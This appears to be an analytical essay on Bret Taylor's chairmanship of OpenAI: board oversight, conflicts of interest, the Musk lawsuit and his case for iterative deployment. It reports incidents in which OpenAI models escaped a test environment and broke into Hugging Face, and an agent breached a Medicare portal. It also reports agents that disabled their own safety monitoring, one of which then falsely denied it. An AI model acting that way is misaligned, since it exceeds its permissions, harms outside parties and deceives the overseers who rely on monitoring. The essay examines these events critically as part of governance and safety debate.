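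Taylor also defended the restructuring, testifying that the Foundation can do more because it can now sell some of its shares to pay for work such as Alzheimer's research. Schizer, working from facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, said that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of the mission that the nonprofit couldn't afford to pursue with a stake worth about $200 billion, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

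On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't settle any of this. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI therefore won without the court deciding whether it had betrayed its mission, whether the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit, or whether oversight by Taylor's board is good enough.

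### What the board knows about management

Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 until the 2023 crisis, testified that the old board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also come to doubt that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for safety were rising. She thought the structure could work only if management kept the board informed. Altman testified that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, and he blamed misunderstandings.

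Taylor's board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the events behind Altman's dismissal, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but never published the full findings. According to the summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down but that his conduct didn't require his removal. The new board expressed full confidence in him, and he rejoined the board.

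Taylor and Summers also answered McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, in The Economist in May 2024, writing that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in months of close contact. They were in a good position to judge how he treated them, but their experience is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors. Readers need the evidence behind the review to judge that. The board may have good reasons to protect the witnesses' confidentiality, but it could have published a fuller account without naming them.

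Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report shows that McCauley's concern outlived the old board. The campaign checked 20 commitments from the restructuring. It rated five compliant and eight presumably compliant, and found none plainly broken. It rated three "potentially noncompliant":

- the rule that only the mission counts on safety and security
- the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources
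- the requirement that most of the Group's directors be independent.

The campaign's main evidence that directors violated the mission-only rule is that OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. This is weak evidence, because directors who think only of the mission can still make mistakes. The campaign's better point is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but that doesn't show what the committee knew beforehand. The campaign wants OpenAI to answer that question in its first annual report on the mission, due around October 2026.

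### Overlapping boards and outside interests

The Foundation's strongest power over the company is its ability to replace the Group's directors. The two boards overlap so much that most of the people who hold that power would have to use it on themselves or on colleagues. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself, and Altman said he had no present plans to.

OpenAI argues that separate boards would fragment its governance. Directors who sit on both must also take annual training on their two sets of duties. The argument about fragmentation has some merit, since directors who know the business well are harder to mislead, but it doesn't justify an overlap of nine directors rather than three or four. Altman has only one vote, and the other directors could dismiss him as chief executive, as their predecessors did.

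Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has invested in companies that supply or work with OpenAI. D'Angelo's Quora, Vélez's Nubank and Vince's BNY are customers. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds its agents on OpenAI's models. Under the agreements, the Group's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

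Taylor promised Robison at Sierra's launch that he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Recusal works well for decisions about Sierra alone, such as the terms of its contract with OpenAI, but less well for general ones. OpenAI's model prices, release dates or a move into customer service could all help or hurt Sierra, and if Taylor stepped out every time, he would miss much of a chair's work. OpenAI doesn't publish a record of his recusals, so outsiders can't check which decisions he sits out.

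## How Taylor weighs safety against commercial pressure

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his research on neural networks, has publicly expressed concern that OpenAI cares more about profit than safety. When el Kaliouby put this to Taylor in November 2024, he answered that OpenAI "is about purpose", so balancing profit against purpose was "not really a question" for him.

This answer is weak by itself, because any company can say it is about purpose. But Taylor also described OpenAI's approach as "responsible iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that developers and society learn from each one before a stronger one arrives. In effect, he argued that releasing products is part of the mission, which would explain why he saw so little need to balance safety against commercial pressure.

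### The case for learning by release

As Taylor put it on Masters of Scale, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can work out in advance all the ways people will misuse a powerful AI model, or what it will do to jobs.
2. People find out by having the technology available in some form.
3. The products also do good directly. Taylor thought ChatGPT was probably doing more for humanity than any other AI product.
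4. So a company that releases its models responsibly is serving its mission.

The first two steps are fairly convincing. Millions of users will find more ways around a model's safeguards than any team of testers. Taylor admitted that he couldn't predict the effects on jobs even in his own market. When el Kaliouby suggested that Sierra's agents displace customer-service staff, he said he didn't know whether companies would cut those teams or just talk to their customers more. He compared the agents to the cash machine, which he believed had changed what bank staff do without reducing their number.

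But the argument also depends on premises that Taylor didn't spell out: early harms will be small enough to undo, the company will act on what it learns even if that delays a product, and whatever brings in revenue also serves the mission.

Taylor gave a good example of how the assumption about small harms can fail. He said that most of the smart people he knows who care about climate wish there were more nuclear power, but that after several breaches of trust "society sort of revoked our license to invest in nuclear". He concluded that AI companies should experiment, but with guardrails. But the nuclear industry learned from its accidents and still lost much of its public support, so even a series of survivable mistakes can be too many. Christiano's more basic worry is an irreversible loss of control, from which nobody could learn anything useful.

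Taylor seems to accept that some systems shouldn't be released at all. He advised businesses to buy AI for narrow jobs, saying that a general-purpose agent that could do anything would be "both not robust and unsafe" and that you would never deploy it. He was talking about the technology of 2024, and models have improved enormously since. But OpenAI now sells a model that can operate almost any software, so it matters a great deal how the company decides that such a system has become safe enough.

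### Monitoring AI that people can't follow

Learning from a release gets harder once people can't understand what the model is doing. Taylor told Heath on Decoder in September 2025 that people would then have to "use technology to monitor the technology". He noted that aircraft and cars already have systems that watch for things too fast or complicated for the person in charge. He left open how much it matters that a human understands the AI, rather than "a supervisor AI that we made to understand it", and called this an important area of research.

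Sierra already does a small version of this. It checks its customer-service agents with fixed rules and with other AI models, which Taylor called supervisor models and said were very effective. But a person can read a conversation about an insurance claim and see whether the supervisor model was right, which nobody could do for a system whose reasoning no one can follow.

The aircraft comparison has a similar gap. A warning system may react faster than the pilot, but its engineers know how it works. A supervisor AI might be as hard to understand as the model it supervises, and might share that model's flaws if developers trained them similarly.

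In 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI had just fired, published an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, was getting less reliable. Korbak had worked on finding out why this had become harder in OpenAI's Astra-class models. The letter also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said publicly that the ability to monitor models this way was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

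Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Jet engines don't fail in this way, since they can't switch off their own sensors and then deny it.

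### Leading the race and slowing down

Taylor told Hoffman on Masters of Scale in August 2024 that safety was "a geopolitical issue, not simply a technology issue". According to Farnam Street's summary of his April 2025 interview, Western democracies must lead in AI development for AGI to benefit humanity, while balancing safety against geopolitical competition. The summary's wording is the podcast's and may not be Taylor's.

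People who hold this view usually argue that somebody will build AGI, and that a democracy is more likely to share the benefits and less likely to use it for repression. If they are right, a safety-minded Western laboratory that stops working on AGI may only let someone worse take the lead.

Being careful takes time that could be used to stay ahead. A country with a long lead can give up some of it for safety, but one with a short lead will be tempted not to, and so will its rivals. Keeping AGI in democratic hands might be a reason to stay ahead of China, but OpenAI's closest competitors, Anthropic and Google, are American, so it isn't a reason to release a model before Google does.

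Taylor generally favors competition. He told Hoffman that the best way to hold big technology companies accountable is to support the start-ups that might replace them, more than to limit the big companies. This works for problems that customers notice, since they can leave a chatbot that gives bad answers, but much less well when a model harms someone who isn't a customer. Competition is then part of the problem, because a company that spends an extra month on safety risks losing sales to one that doesn't.

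### The bubble, advertising and profit

Taylor is relaxed about a possible crash, although he expects many investors to lose a lot of money. He was a student at Stanford during the dot-com boom, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn’t Be All Bad* (2025). On Decoder he said people who were excited about the internet in 1999 had been more or less right. Webvan failed at delivering groceries, but Instacart later built a healthy business on a similar idea. Many companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the buyers of their cable put it to use.

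This is reasonable as economic history, but it is less comforting for OpenAI. Cable carries the same traffic whoever owns it, whereas OpenAI is structured so that a nonprofit controls the technology. Taylor's board cared who controlled the mission when it turned down Musk's offer, but if OpenAI ran out of money, its creditors and new investors might care less.

OpenAI still loses money, as Taylor testified at the Musk trial. Internal documents obtained by The Information projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). Losses on that scale make a company depend on investors, who will want new products and growing sales.

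Advertising is the clearest case of commercial pressure changing a decision. In October 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort" and said they "fundamentally misalign" the interests of users and the company, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI said it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month tier. It promised to label them clearly, separate them from the answers and keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

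OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended putting ads in ChatGPT as part of the mission, which she said was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). Taylor discussed the ads on Big Technology Podcast a week later. The episode's description lists them among the topics but doesn't give his opinion (Kantrowitz's *Is AI Killing Software?* (2026)).

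Friar has a point, because someone has to pay for free access and most of humanity can't afford a subscription, but Altman's earlier objection still stands. Taylor's own company, Sierra, generally charges only when its agent resolves the customer's problem, and he told Heath that he likes this model because it aligns the incentives of buyer and seller. An advertiser, by contrast, pays for attention whether or not ChatGPT's answer helped. Advertising can still increase revenue and advance the mission, but OpenAI has to work to keep the two aligned, so it does have to balance them.

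### Leike's charge

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligence, made the best-known accusation from inside the company. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on Twitter that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company created the SSC later that month.

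Six months later, el Kaliouby asked Taylor about several executives who had recently left. He said he was grateful to them, and that Silicon Valley has depended on people moving between companies since the days of the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor. El Kaliouby hadn't asked about Leike, and Taylor's explanation fits most departures, but it doesn't address the concerns of someone who says he left because of safety.

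### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped from an environment that should have kept them offline and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this, and nobody there knew about it for several days. Perrigo described it as the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about.

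Taylor appears to have made no published comment on the break-in or on the other incidents, departures, lawsuit and proposal described below, though he may have discussed them somewhere less prominent. His colleagues' statements don't establish his views. His 2024 argument can still be compared with what happened.

The break-in doesn't fit that argument very well. It happened before release, so keeping the models off the market wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. Iterative deployment is a theory of how to learn from the public's use of a model, and it offers little guidance on a model that does damage while its developers are still testing it.

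OpenAI's own report said that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, so ignorance wasn't the main problem either. The company had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to continue reckless and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

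The New York Times then reported that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives told them the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no new security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced this part of the report and argued that management should go and the board should be liable if it did nothing.

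Marcus is a longtime critic of the company, and the newspaper's account relies partly on anonymous workers, although its reporters also saw messages. If the account is right, it is the most direct evidence against Taylor's answer to Hinton, because the executives chose a launch date over safety even though they had the early warning that learning by experience is supposed to provide.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent blamed "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim (2026), *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times (2026), *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court may reject these allegations, but they bear directly on the first step of Taylor's argument,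 because a company that could have foreseen this attack can't defend itself by saying that nobody can foresee everything.

OpenAI responded to the break-in by asking METR, an independent research group, to investigate. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. By mid-October, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

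A company that believes in learning from experience should publish such cases, but OpenAI was sometimes slow to do so. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government heard about it only in September. Australia's prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The known harms have so far mostly been limited, as Taylor's argument requires, but nobody planned it that way, and future harms might not be limited.

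### The safety staff who left

Learning from mistakes also depends on people willing to report them, and OpenAI lost several safety staff in 2026. In July it announced that a top safety and policy executive was leaving, one of a series of departures before its planned stock-market listing (Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). The announcement doesn't show that the executive left over safety.

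The three dismissals that prompted the open letter are harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

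Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, even from well-meaning staff. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage others from speaking up, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to do so. They addressed the letter to the SSC, among others, and asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, protect its ability to monitor its models and set clear rules for talking to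 outside safety groups. They also wrote that Balesni had discussed his monitoring work with board members, whom they didn't name.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit around the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports (2026), in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

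Taylor worries that AI will lose the public's trust as nuclear power did. Robinson draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry and wants AI companies to adopt the kind of precautions it takes. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator before it starts a reactor, and can't discover the dangers by switching it on. Taylor's guardrails could in principle be that strict, but then much less of the learning would come from release.

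### The proposal to limit superintelligence

In September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing each limit.

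Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control to it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also argued people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. This is a much firmer answer to the question Taylor left open on Decoder. If they are right, a supervisor AI isn't enough, and people have to keep some understanding of the system themselves.

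A shared limit would also ease the conflict between leading the race and being careful, since no laboratory would lose its place by stopping where its rivals stop. But the proposal binds nobody until they agree to it. OpenAI also says that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and both will make agreement hard.

Agreeing on a measure could be hard too. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

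Anthropic also showed that a company can act alone. Hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Six weeks is short, and Anthropic faces commercial pressure too, but the delay applies to training, before there is a model to test or sell. Limits only on releases wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.
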